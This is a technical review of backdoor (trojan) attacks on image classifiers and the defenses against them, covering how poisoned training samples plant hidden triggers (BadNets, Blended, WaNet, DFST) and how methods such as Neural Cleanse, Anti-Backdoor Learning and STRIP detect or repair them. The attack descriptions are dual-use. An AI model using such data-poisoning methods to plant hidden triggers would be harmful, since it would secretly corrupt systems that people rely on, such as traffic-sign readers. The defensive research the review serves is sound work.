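# Run-time detection and repair of backdoor triggers in image classifiers

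## Backdoored image classifiers and what a run-time defense has to do

A backdoor attack, also called a trojan attack, is carried out while an image classifier is being trained. The resulting model labels ordinary images correctly, but when an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it outputs a target label chosen by the attacker. Some defenses clean the training data or inspect the trained network before it is deployed. Run-time defenses work after deployment, on each image as it arrives. They may flag images that contain a trigger, try to recover the correct label, or do both. A defense can be good at flagging images but poor at recovering labels, and both flagging and recovery can cause errors on images without a trigger.

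### How a backdoor gets in

The standard example is a traffic-sign classifier from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). It sorted American signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To implant the backdoor, the attacker takes some of the training photographs of stop signs, pastes a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and changes the label to "speed limit". The attacker adds these poisoned samples to the ordinary photographs, and training adjusts the network's weights to fit the labels as usual. Since a stop sign with a yellow square always has the label "speed limit", the network learns the square as it would any other useful feature.

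The backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. It labeled 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs, and about 94% when the trigger was a small picture of a bomb or a flower. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

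A customer who tests such a network on held-out photographs will find almost nothing wrong, because those photographs contain no trigger. Retraining the network for a new task may not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers on clean Swedish signs, the new network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A network with no backdoor, retrained the same way, scored only 2.5 points lower on images with the trigger than on clean ones.

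The attack also left traces in the American network's activations. In a version that assigned random wrong labels to signs with the trigger, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer activated only when the trigger was present. An image's latent representation is the vector of activations it produces at an intermediate layer, and several run-time defenses check this vector for evidence of a trigger.

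Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs the whole training procedure, such as a contractor, but an attacker can succeed with much less control. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) considered an insider who adds a few images to a face-recognition data set without knowing the model or the other training images. Around 50 poisoned samples in a set of about 600,000 made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. The poisoned samples in both studies have false labels, while clean-label attacks keep the labels correct, which makes the samples harder to find by checking labels against images.

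A run-time defender starts work when the model is already in use, and usually does not know whether the model has a backdoor, what the trigger looks like or which label is the target. Most defenses assume that the defender has a small set of trusted clean images. The attacker only has to get the deployed model to process a triggered input (an image carrying the trigger), for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. Many papers call such an image a poisoned input, which is easy to confuse with the poisoned samples used in training.

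### The attacks and the images used in tests

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a shared codebase for comparing methods, implements 20 attacks. The following five recur in tests of run-time defenses.

In later papers "BadNets" means an attack with a fixed patch. Let x be the image, k the trigger pattern and m a mask equal to 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. With ⊙ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the triggered image is

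x ⊙ (1 − m) + k ⊙ m.

The Blended attack of Chen and colleagues instead lays a faint picture k over the whole image x, producing α·k + (1 − α)·x, where α is the opacity of the overlay. The attack works better as α rises, so the attacker can use a low α in the training data, where people might notice the pattern, and a higher one at run time.

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, use a slight, smooth warp as the trigger, without adding anything to the image. The warp is the same for every image, and it worked on 99.55% of CIFAR-10 test images. They also trained the network on correctly labeled images with other, random warps, so that only the chosen warp sets off the backdoor.

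Nguyen and Tran's earlier Input-Aware attack, described in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image instead of relying on a shared pattern. A trigger made for one image mostly fails on another. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model still correctly labelled 88.16% of images that carried a trigger made for a different image.

*Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces the deep feature space trojan, or DFST. Its trigger is a sunset style, applied by a generative model trained to make any picture look as if it were taken at sunset. A network poisoned this way may learn only a shortcut, such as a purplish tint, which a defender could find. To prevent this, the attackers find the neurons that respond most strongly to the trigger, generate images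 that excite those neurons, and retrain the network on those images with the correct labels. They repeat this until the network has to rely on subtler features of the style.

For a defender, the main difference between triggers is where they appear in the image. A patch occupies one spot, and covering that spot disables it. An overlay, a warp or a sunset effect affects the whole image, including the parts needed to recognize the object.

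Three small data sets dominate the tests. MNIST has 60,000 grayscale training images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 color training images of everyday objects and animals in ten classes, each 32 × 32 pixels. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has about 39,000 training images of signs in 43 classes, which experimenters usually shrink to 32 × 32 pixels. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defense and found that over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers who want larger images but need to limit computation often use a small subset of ImageNet's classes. At the common size of 224 × 224 pixels, each image has 49 times as many pixels as one from CIFAR-10, so a defense that searches or rewrites the image has much more to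 process.

### Where a defender can act

*Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) sorts defenses by the stage of the model's life at which they apply. Four of the five stages concern backdoors, and the other covers tampering with the weights of a model already installed on a device.

| Point of action | What the defender needs | What the defense delivers |
|---|---|---|
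| Training data | The training set, before training begins | A cleaned data set, with suspicious samples set apart |
| Training procedure | Full control over how the model learns | A model without the backdoor, despite poisoned data |
| Trained model | The model, often with a small clean data set | A verdict on the model, a guess at the target label, or a repaired model |
| Incoming input | The image, and in most methods some access to the model | A flag on the image, or a corrected prediction |

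A company that buys a trained classifier can't clean the training data or supervise the training, but it can inspect the model if the seller provides the weights. White-box defenders can read the weights or internal activations, while black-box defenders see only the model's outputs. Run-time defenses exist for both situations, and all of them must be fast, since an incoming image of a road sign can't be checked overnight the way training data can.

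Cheng and colleagues point out that a detector that watches inputs cannot reveal a model's backdoor until somebody uses it. However, *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) notes that a defense running during operation may identify who is trying to exploit the backdoor, which no inspection of the model could do. An operator can also do both, scanning a model before deployment and watching its inputs afterward.

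### When rejecting the image is not enough

The simplest response to a flagged image is to refuse it, and for some systems that is good enough. In the face-recognition tests by Chen and colleagues, the system could already return "not sure" when its confidence was 0.85 or lower. If a door lock refuses anyone wearing suspicious glasses, an attacker stays outside, and an employee refused by mistake can try again or call a guard.

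Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Kill it with FIRE* that a traffic-sign classifier cannot ignore a sign just because it has a sticker, since the sign still applies and the vehicle needs the correct reading. Rejecting the input may even help the attacker. If the vehicle disregards every stop sign with a sticker, the sticker does much the same damage as it would without the defense. Whether this happens depends on what else the vehicle can rely on, such as a map or a cautious driver, but a classifier that returns nothing leaves the problem to another part of the system.

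Repair is any step that replaces the backdoored prediction with a new one meant to be the true label. One form of repair is purification, which alters the image so that the trigger stops working and then classifies the image again. Other methods leave the image unchanged and correct the computation inside the network.

### Measuring detection and repair

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies as the target label. Two more metrics apply to detectors. The detection rate is the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags.

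Measuring repair requires another metric, poisoned accuracy, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies as their true label. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 stop signs with a trigger sticker as speed-limit signs. After a defense blurs the images, the model classifies 5 as speed-limit signs, 40 as stop signs and 55 as warning signs, at which a vehicle still would not stop. The attack success rate has fallen from 90% to 5%, but poisoned accuracy is only 40%.

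Attack success rate also depends on which images the experimenter counts. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it over the entire test set, including images that already belong to the target class. With ten equally large classes, even a flawless classifier would therefore have an attack success rate of 10%. Excluding images of the target class removes this problem.

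Metric names vary between papers. *AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses "poisoned repair rate" for poisoned accuracy and "clean detection rate" for one minus the false positive rate.

### The arithmetic of detection and repair

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | Detection rate |
| f | False positive rate |
| p | Share of triggered inputs among all incoming images |
| a, r | Accuracy on flagged triggered inputs, before and after repair |
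| u | Accuracy on triggered inputs that the detector misses |
| c, c′ | Accuracy on wrongly flagged clean inputs, before and after repair |

Triggered inputs either raise a flag, in which case the defense repairs them with accuracy r, or slip through and get the backdoored model's own answer, with accuracy u. Therefore

poisoned accuracy = t·r + (1 − t)·u.

Against a strong attack, u is close to zero, so poisoned accuracy is roughly t·r. It can be higher if the detector mostly misses images on which the trigger failed. A high t helps little when r is low. Usman and colleagues detected 88.26% of DFST images on CIFAR-10, but masking the pixels they identified as responsible brought poisoned accuracy to only 4.6%. Since the second term of the formula cannot be negative, r was at most 4.6/88.26, or about 5%.

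There is also an upper limit on r, which clean accuracy may overstate because a sticker hides part of the sign. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, a network with no backdoor scored 90.0% on clean signs and 82.0% on signs with the yellow square. A repair that disables the backdoor without restoring what the sticker covers cannot be expected to do much better than 82.0%.

Now take the whole stream of images. Flagged triggered inputs make up a share p·t of it, and repair changes their accuracy from a to r. Wrongly flagged clean inputs make up a share (1 − p)·f, and their accuracy goes from c to c′, usually downwards. Repair does not touch the rest. The change in overall accuracy is

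p·t·(r − a) − (1 − p)·f·(c − c′),

so repair raises overall accuracy only if

p·t·(r − a) > (1 − p)·f·(c − c′).

The hardest quantity to know in advance is p, because the attacker decides how often to use the trigger. In a test set where half the images are triggered, like the one used for AntidoteRT, p is 0.5, so the factors p and 1 − p cancel and false positives seem to do little harm. On a real road, p might be one in a million, or zero for years.

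Some defenses skip detection and purify every image, which corresponds to t = f = 1 in the formulas. Poisoned accuracy is then r, but the loss of accuracy from purification applies to all clean images. The condition becomes p·(r − a) > (1 − p)·(c − c′), where a and c are now the undefended model's accuracy on all triggered and all clean images, respectively.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the two designs can differ. Of 10,000 images, 200 carry a trigger (p = 0.02). The detector flags 90% of triggered images and 5% of clean ones. Every triggered image fools the undefended model (a = u = 0), but after purification the model classifies 80% of them correctly (r = 0.8). Purification lowers accuracy on clean images from 90% to 70%.

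With the detector in front, the defense purifies 180 of the 200 triggered images and classifies 144 of them correctly, for a poisoned accuracy of 72%. It also purifies 490 of the 9,800 clean images and loses 98 correct answers there, for a net gain of 46. Without the detector, the defense purifies every image. It classifies 160 triggered images correctly, for a poisoned accuracy of 80%, but loses 1,960 correct answers on the clean ones, for a net loss of 1,800. Poisoned accuracy alone therefore favors the design without the detector, even though that design makes the classifier far worse overall.

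The net benefit depends strongly on p, the share of images that carry a trigger. If only 100 of the 10,000 images are triggered, the design with the detector gains 72 correct answers and loses 99. It breaks even when about 1.4% of images are triggered, while purifying every image breaks even only at 20%. To break even at 2%, a purifier without a detector would have to lose no more than about 1.6 percentage points of accuracy on clean images.

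This analysis treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which is rarely true on a road. If misreading a triggered sign does w times the harm of misreading a clean one, the left-hand side of the condition is multiplied by w. In the example with 200 triggered images, purifying everything would be worthwhile once w exceeded about 12. If a rejected image counts as a wrong answer, r and c′ are both zero and rejection cannot raise overall accuracy. Rejection is therefore worthwhile only where a wrong answer is more dangerous than no answer.

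## Defenses applied before deployment: filtering training data and reconstructing the trigger

A run-time defense leaves the backdoor in the network and deals with its effects one image at a time. Defenses applied before deployment try either to keep the network from learning the backdoor or to find the trigger in a trained network and use it to repair the network.

### Finding poisoned samples by their latent representations

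A network with the traffic-sign backdoor labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a yellow square as "speed limit". It responds to the features of a speed-limit sign in the first case and to the features of a stop sign plus the square in the second. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference in the network's activations.

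The defender first trains a network on the untrusted data, so the network learns any backdoor the data contains. The defender then runs every training image through the network, records the last hidden layer's activations as a vector, and groups the vectors by label. For each label, independent component analysis reduces each vector to about ten numbers, and k-means splits the vectors into two clusters. If the label is the attacker's target, one cluster should contain the genuine images and the other the poisoned samples.

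K-means produces two clusters whether or not a class is poisoned, so the defender needs a way to tell which clusters are suspicious. One quick test is to compare their sizes, since clean classes tend to split roughly in half, while a class with 15% poison splits 85 to 15. Another test is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Neither test is fully reliable. One clean class split 70 to 30, and the silhouette scores overlapped, with poisoned classes scoring as low as 0.09 and clean classes as high as 0.11.

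The most reliable test takes longer. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new network without it, and uses that network to classify the removed images. Let l be the number of images that get their original label, and p the number that get the most common other label. If l/p is below 1, the cluster is probably poisoned, and the most common other label is probably the images' true label. In ten comparisons, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

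On MNIST with 10% poison, the clusters separated poisoned from genuine samples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. On American traffic signs, the accuracy was 100% with 15% or 33% of the target class poisoned.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues then repaired the MNIST network by giving the poisoned samples their true labels and continuing the training. This took 14 epochs (passes through the samples), compared with 80 for training from scratch. On a mixture of clean and triggered images, the error rate fell from 31–35% in each class to at most 1.6%. The network must therefore have classified nearly all the triggered digits correctly, which a lower attack success rate alone would not show. Unlike any run-time defense, this method had a whole cluster of images with the same trigger and a second network, trained without them, to identify what they showed.

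*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) applies tools from robust statistics to the same kind of evidence. The method examines the covariance of the latent representations, or how the activations vary together across images, because poisoned samples that share a trigger can add a distinctive pattern to it. A NeurIPS reviewer (2018) objected that the experiments did not test whether unusual but harmless images would fool the algorithm.

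A more serious problem is that some triggers leave less distinctive activations. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) used both methods to pick out the most suspicious 1% of a poisoned CIFAR-10 training set. Both methods did well against BadNets and a similar patch attack, but poorly against four others, including Blended and Input-Aware. The researchers suggest that complex triggers covering the whole image produce activations that are hard to separate from those of clean images.

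### Using the speed of learning

Anti-Backdoor Learning instead identifies poisoned samples by how quickly the network learns them. Li, Koren and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and recorded the training loss, a measure of how badly the network fits a sample's label. In every case the loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, and for six of the attacks the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs. A trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the many ways a cat can look. An attacker can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn makes a weak backdoor or requires more poisoned samples.

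Deleting every sample with a low loss after a few epochs misses some poisoned samples, whose loss is still high at that point, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned samples. After more epochs, many clean samples have a low loss too. Li, Koren and colleagues therefore change the training in two stages.

For the first 20 of 100 epochs, the network minimizes the average of

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

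over all samples, where ℓ is the loss on a sample and γ is a threshold, set at 0.5. Training lowers the loss of a sample above the threshold as usual, but pushes it back up once it falls below. Clean samples stay near the threshold, while poisoned samples, which the network learns much faster, still drop below it. At the end of this stage the defender isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.

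For the remaining 80 epochs, the network minimizes

(average ℓ over the other samples) − (average ℓ over the isolated samples).

The minus sign makes the network unlearn the isolated samples, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target label. This works even though most of the poisoned samples remain in the training set. When half of the training set was poisoned with BadNets, unlearning 1% of the set reduced attack success from 100% to 4.98%. At 70% poisoning, the method failed against Blended and Input-Aware, with attack success above 60%.

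Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.73% to 7.69%. On GTSRB and a subset of ImageNet, which were tested against fewer attacks, it fell to 7.27% and 6.00%. Blended was one of the harder attacks to defend against, with success rates between 16% and 25% on the three data sets. Li, Koren and colleagues think this is because its faint overlay resembles patterns in clean images.

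Even with entirely clean training data, the method lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on GTSRB and 1.6 on the ImageNet subset. Isolating more samples removes the backdoor more thoroughly but lowers clean accuracy further, because the network then unlearns more clean samples.

Li, Koren and colleagues did not report poisoned accuracy, so their results don't show how often the network recovers the true label. The unlearning step trains the network not to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign, but doesn't train it to classify the sign as a stop sign. To do that, the network has to rely on what it has learned from ordinary stop signs.

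*Mellivora Capensis* (2024) reverses the unlearning step by making a network forget the samples that look clean, then retraining it on the rest. The resulting network specializes in the backdoor, so the defender can use it to separate poisoned samples from clean ones and then train a clean model without any trusted images.

In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues judge filtering effective against patch triggers with false labels, but point out that an attacker can also edit the weights of a finished model. Better filtering algorithms cannot detect this attack, because it leaves no trace in the training data.

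### Neural Cleanse: searching a finished model for its trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) starts with a trained model and a set of correctly labeled clean images. The method assumes that a backdoor is a shortcut. Getting the model to classify an arbitrary image as "speed limit" should normally require changing a large part of the image, but changing a few pixels is enough if "speed limit" is the backdoor's target label.

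The defender takes each label y in turn and treats it as a possible target. With the mask m and pattern k of the BadNets attack, the search minimizes

ℓ(y, f(x ⊙ (1 − m) + k ⊙ m)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images x, where f is the network and |m| is the sum of all values in the mask. The first term is small when the pattern makes the network output y. The second penalizes large masks, since without it the search could simply paint a complete speed-limit sign over every image. Mask values may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which lets the defender use gradient descent. During the search, the weight λ changes automatically so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the images.

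The result is one candidate trigger for each label. Most of them should be large, because most labels have no backdoor, and the defender looks for one that is unusually small. To do this, Wang and colleagues take the median mask size and calculate how far each mask is from it. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index is

|mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

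where the constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label is suspicious if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose ten labels have mask sizes 15, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 80. The median is 69 and the MAD is 6.5. The first label has an index of 54/9.6, or about 5.6, and every other label is below 1.2. The mean and standard deviation would work less well here, because the outlier would shift the mean and inflate the standard deviation.

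Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. Four had a BadNets backdoor triggered by a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were backdoored with Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. The index was above 3 for all six models and below 2 for their clean counterparts. The search also wrongly flagged 23 uninfected labels in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, and one in a Trojan Attack model.

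Running the search for every label took 5.2 hours on the model with 1,283 labels. Stopping it early for labels that looked harmless reduced this to 1.3 hours. For the largest models, with 2,622 labels and bigger images, a full search could take 17 days.

The reconstructed trigger often differs from the attacker's. On GTSRB the two nearly matched, with a mask size of 14.7 compared with 16 for the original square. In one Trojan model, however, the search found another pattern that activated the same backdoor but was less than a tenth the size of the original and in a different part of the image. Both patterns still strongly activated the same neurons in the second-to-last layer.

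### Filtering, pruning and unlearning

The reconstructed trigger has three uses, the first of which is a run-time filter. Wang and colleagues find the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most strongly to the reconstructed trigger, and flag any incoming image that activates them above a threshold. At a false positive rate of 5%, the filter detected over 98% of triggered inputs for the four BadNets models, but only 95.7% and 71.5% for the two Trojan models.

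The defender can also prune the network by setting the output of these neurons to zero. Pruning 1% of them is not enough, because other neurons can also carry the backdoor. On GTSRB, the defender had to prune about 30% of the layer's neurons to bring attack success close to zero, which lowered clean accuracy by 5 points. Pruning an earlier layer worked better and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points on all four BadNets models. In one Trojan model, pruning 30% reduced the success of the reconstructed trigger to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time, so a defender who tested only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the repair had mostly worked.

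The third use, unlearning, gave the best results. The defender takes 10% of the original training images, adds the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of them without changing their labels, and trains the network on this set for one epoch. Unlike the unlearning in Anti-Backdoor Learning, this gives the network the correct labels for images with a trigger. Attack success fell to 6.7% or less in all six models. Clean accuracy fell most on GTSRB, by 3.6 points, and rose in four of the other models. The reconstructed trigger was essential in the BadNets models, where training on clean images alone left attack success above 93%.

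### Why the search needs a small, fixed trigger

The search looks for a single mask and pattern that work on every image. If the trigger differs for each image, as in the Input-Aware attack, such a pattern may not exist. A warp, as in WaNet, moves pixels instead of covering them, so no fixed pattern can describe it exactly. The search may still find another pattern that activates the backdoor, but it isn't guaranteed to be small. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction works well against reusable patches but poorly against triggers made for individual images.

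Detection also requires the trigger to be small compared with the changes needed for labels without a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on GTSRB beyond 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, its mask was no longer unusually small and the test missed it. A faint overlay can cause the same problem. An overlay with 20% opacity on a 32 × 32 image has a mask value of 0.2 at each of 1,024 pixels, for a total of about 205, compared with 196 for a solid 14 × 14 square. The test therefore treats the overlay as a larger trigger than the square, unless the search finds a smaller pattern that also works.

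The anomaly index also assumes that most labels have no backdoor. On GTSRB it became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 labels were targets, although the search still reconstructed the triggers. When one label had nine triggers in different places, a single run found only one, but three rounds of searching and unlearning reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%. Finding a trigger that works only on stop signs requires a separate search for every pair of source and target labels, which multiplies the computation by the number of labels.

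### Carrying the reconstructed trigger into deployment

Neural Cleanse's filter flags an image but doesn't identify what it shows. In *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021) use the reconstructed trigger to do both. Their "in-flight" defense begins after another method has correctly found the target label and reconstructed a trigger.

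The reconstructed trigger may look quite different from the real one, so subtracting it from an incoming image would not be reliable. But the two should have similar effects deep inside the network, so the defender adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images of every class except the target and records their latent representations. The defender then fits a probability distribution to the representations for each class. For the target class, the distribution is based on clean images without the trigger.

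At run time, the defense checks only images that the network assigns to the target label. It calculates how likely each image's latent representation is under each distribution. If the target class fits best, the defense keeps the prediction. If "stop sign with trigger" fits better, it flags the image and changes the label to "stop sign". The defense needs no adjustable threshold or retraining, and it used 100 clean images per class in the main tests.

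Li, Xiang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with three triggers: a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, a single bright pixel, and a small white square. The poisoned samples came either from one class or from all nine classes other than the target. For comparison, they ran Neural Cleanse's filter and used its unlearning step to recover the true class.

| Trigger and source classes | In-flight: detected | In-flight: correct class | Neural Cleanse filter: detected | Neural Cleanse unlearning: correct class |
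|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard, one | 99.2% | 83.9% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| Chessboard, nine | 99.97% | 69.5% | 99.6% | 87.7% |
| Single pixel, one | 98.1% | 77.3% | 80.9% | 88.3% |
| Single pixel, nine | 94.5% | 63.2% | 90.4% | 89.6% |
| White square, one | 98.5% | 86.1% | 0% | 86.7% |
| White square, nine | 99.9% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 80.9% |

The in-flight defense had no false positives in these tests, while the filter wrongly flagged about 5% of clean images. Unlearning recovered the true class more often in five of the six cases, but it used a tenth of the training set and depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. In the last row, the share of correct classes ranged from 11% to 81% depending on the rate; the table gives the best result.

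The first two columns of results show the gap between detection and repair. To detect a trigger, the defense only has to distinguish genuine members of the target class from everything else. Recovering the label is harder because the defense has to pick the right one of the nine remaining classes, using activations that the trigger has already pushed toward the target.

Li, Xiang and colleagues also tried the method on earlier layers of the network. With the single-pixel trigger and nine source classes, moving four layers back raised detection from 94.5% to 99.8%, but the share of correct classes fell from 63.2% to 37.1%. The earlier layer contained less information about the object, so choosing the layer by detection rate would have made the repair much worse.

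On MNIST, where the classes are easier to tell apart, the defense recovered the true class for at least 94% of triggered images. On a face data set with 20 people and only five clean images per person, it detected nearly all triggered images but identified the correct person only 72% or 55% of the time, depending on the trigger. The false positive rate on the face data was 14%, but that was probably only two mistakes, since there were at most 15 clean test images of the target person.

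These results apply only when the earlier search finds the backdoor and identifies the correct target label. Otherwise, the in-flight defense lacks the information it needs.

A defense can also fail because of how it uses the reconstructed trigger. B3D, a black-box method in the same comparison, adds the trigger to each incoming image and flags the image if the output barely changes. This test catches images that already have the trigger, but it also flags genuine images of the target class. With the chessboard trigger and nine source classes, B3D flagged 98.7% of triggered images and 99.6% of clean ones.

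### Recent methods that skip the pixel search

Searching for a pattern for each label is slow. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, report that Neural Cleanse takes over eight days for a model with 250 classes, and that BARBIE, a recent method, takes over five hours for one with 200. Their method, DFBScanner, examines only the weights of the final layer, so it doesn't need images or run the network.

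This layer gives class i the score wᵢ · z + bᵢ, where z is the image's latent representation, wᵢ is a vector of weights and bᵢ is a constant. For the backdoor to work, the target class must get the highest score whenever the trigger is present. Training on poisoned samples therefore tends to enlarge the target's weights or its constant, or to change how the weights are distributed. The effect depends on the trigger and the network, so DFBScanner combines several measurements and compares the result with typical values for clean models.

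Yu and colleagues tested it on more than 5,000 backdoored models with 20 types of trigger. It detected 97.17% of them and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models, taking about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. The best competing method that needed no data detected less than 65%.

Even this error rate could be a problem when scanning a website that hosts thousands of models, which is one of the uses Yu and colleagues suggest. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scan of 100,000 models would correctly flag about 97 and wrongly flag about 950. A slower method such as Neural Cleanse could then check the flagged models. DFBScanner also identifies the likely target label, but it doesn't remove the backdoor or detect triggered images.

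Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, do remove the backdoor. They also look for a shortcut to each label, but in the latent representation instead of the pixels. For each class k, they find the shortest vector s that, when added to the latent representation of every clean image, makes the network output k:

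minimize ½‖s‖² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (zᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

This problem is convex, so a solver can reliably find the best answer. For each class j, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so there is one condition per class regardless of the number of images. An unusually short vector reveals the target label. The defender then adds this vector to the latent representation of each clean image and retrains the network to still give the correct label.

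The method does not describe the trigger in pixels, so it can represent a warp or an overlay as easily as a patch. It still assumes that the trigger shifts all images by a small amount in roughly the same direction inside the network. The defender needs the network's weights and a small set of clean images similar to the training data. Iwahana and colleagues report that the method removes backdoors more effectively than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a reduced version of ImageNet, while keeping accuracy on clean images high.

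### What a deployer gains, and what a deployer may lack

A repaired network needs no run-time detector and takes no longer to classify an image than before. The repair lasts unless somebody tampers with the weights again. A run-time defense requires extra computation for every image it checks.

A lasting repair can still lower accuracy across all clean images. Unlearning on GTSRB lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. If the repaired network classified 90% of triggered signs correctly and the original classified none correctly, the repair would raise overall accuracy only if at least about 4% of incoming images were triggered. Models whose clean accuracy also rose after unlearning had no such trade-off.

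The main obstacle to using these defenses is lack of access. A company that buys a finished classifier can use neither Activation Clustering nor Anti-Backdoor Learning. Neural Cleanse needs the weights and some clean images, and its repairs require permission to change the network. A supplier may offer the model only as an online service or forbid changes to it. If the system has passed a safety certification, changing the weights may mean testing it again.

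Yu and colleagues consider attackers who insert a backdoor into a model that is already running, by flipping bits in the computer's memory. A scan before deployment cannot catch this, although a scan that takes a millisecond could be repeated often.

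## STRIP and later detectors: flagging an input without repairing it

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) suits a defender who can't inspect or change the network, because it needs only the network's predicted probabilities and a small set of clean images. It exploits the main strength of a fixed trigger, which is that it works on many different images. If a yellow square makes the network call any sign a speed-limit sign, the square should still do so when the defender blends another picture into the image.

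### Blending images and measuring entropy

When an image x arrives, the defender blends it with each of N randomly chosen clean images and has the network classify the blends. If x is an ordinary picture of a cat, a blend with a truck may look like a cat, a truck or neither, so the network spreads its probability over several classes. If x contains a strong trigger, the network still gives almost all the probability to the target label.

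Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Let yᵢ be the probability of class i for blend n. The entropy of that prediction is

Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ,

which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 3.32 when ten classes have equal shares. The score for x is the average over all blends,

H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N,

and the defender flags x if H is at or below a threshold.

Since the defender has no triggered images, they have to set the threshold using clean ones. Gao and colleagues calculate H for clean images, fit a normal distribution to the scores, and choose the threshold that gives the desired false positive rate. For one CIFAR-10 model, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 0.97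 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27, close to the 0.28 that Gao and colleagues used.

The following example uses invented probabilities and only three blends. The target label is "horse", and the seven classes not shown have zero probability.

| Blended with | Clean cat: P(cat), P(truck), P(horse) | Entropy | Cat with trigger: P(cat), P(truck), P(horse) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A truck | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.30 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.16 |
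| Another truck | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 1.16 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.97 | 0.22 |
| A horse | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 1.36 | 0.005, 0.005, 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Average | | 1.27 | | 0.16 |

With a threshold of 0.28, the clean cat passes and the cat with the trigger raises a flag.

STRIP's score averages the uncertainty of the individual predictions without comparing them. If the network confidently labeled three blends of a clean image "cat", "truck" and "horse", the score would be close to zero and STRIP would flag the image, even though the label changed every time. STRIP therefore depends on the network being unsure about blends of clean images.

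### What STRIP caught and missed

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each of five cases, using 100 blends per image. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected every triggered image in four cases: one on MNIST, two on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB. In the fifth, a nine-pixel square on MNIST, it missed 1.85% of triggered images, although they write that misses were always below 1% at this false positive rate.

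STRIP also worked on triggers too large for Neural Cleanse's size test. When the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture covering the whole CIFAR-10 image, every triggered image still scored lower than every clean one. In another CIFAR-10 test, most of the triggered images that got past STRIP had also failed to fool the network, so those misses did little harm.

Ten blends were enough on GTSRB. Creating and classifying them took 6.1 milliseconds and the ordinary prediction took 4.6, so doing both in sequence takes more than twice as long as the prediction alone. Running them in parallel would shorten the delay but not reduce the computation.

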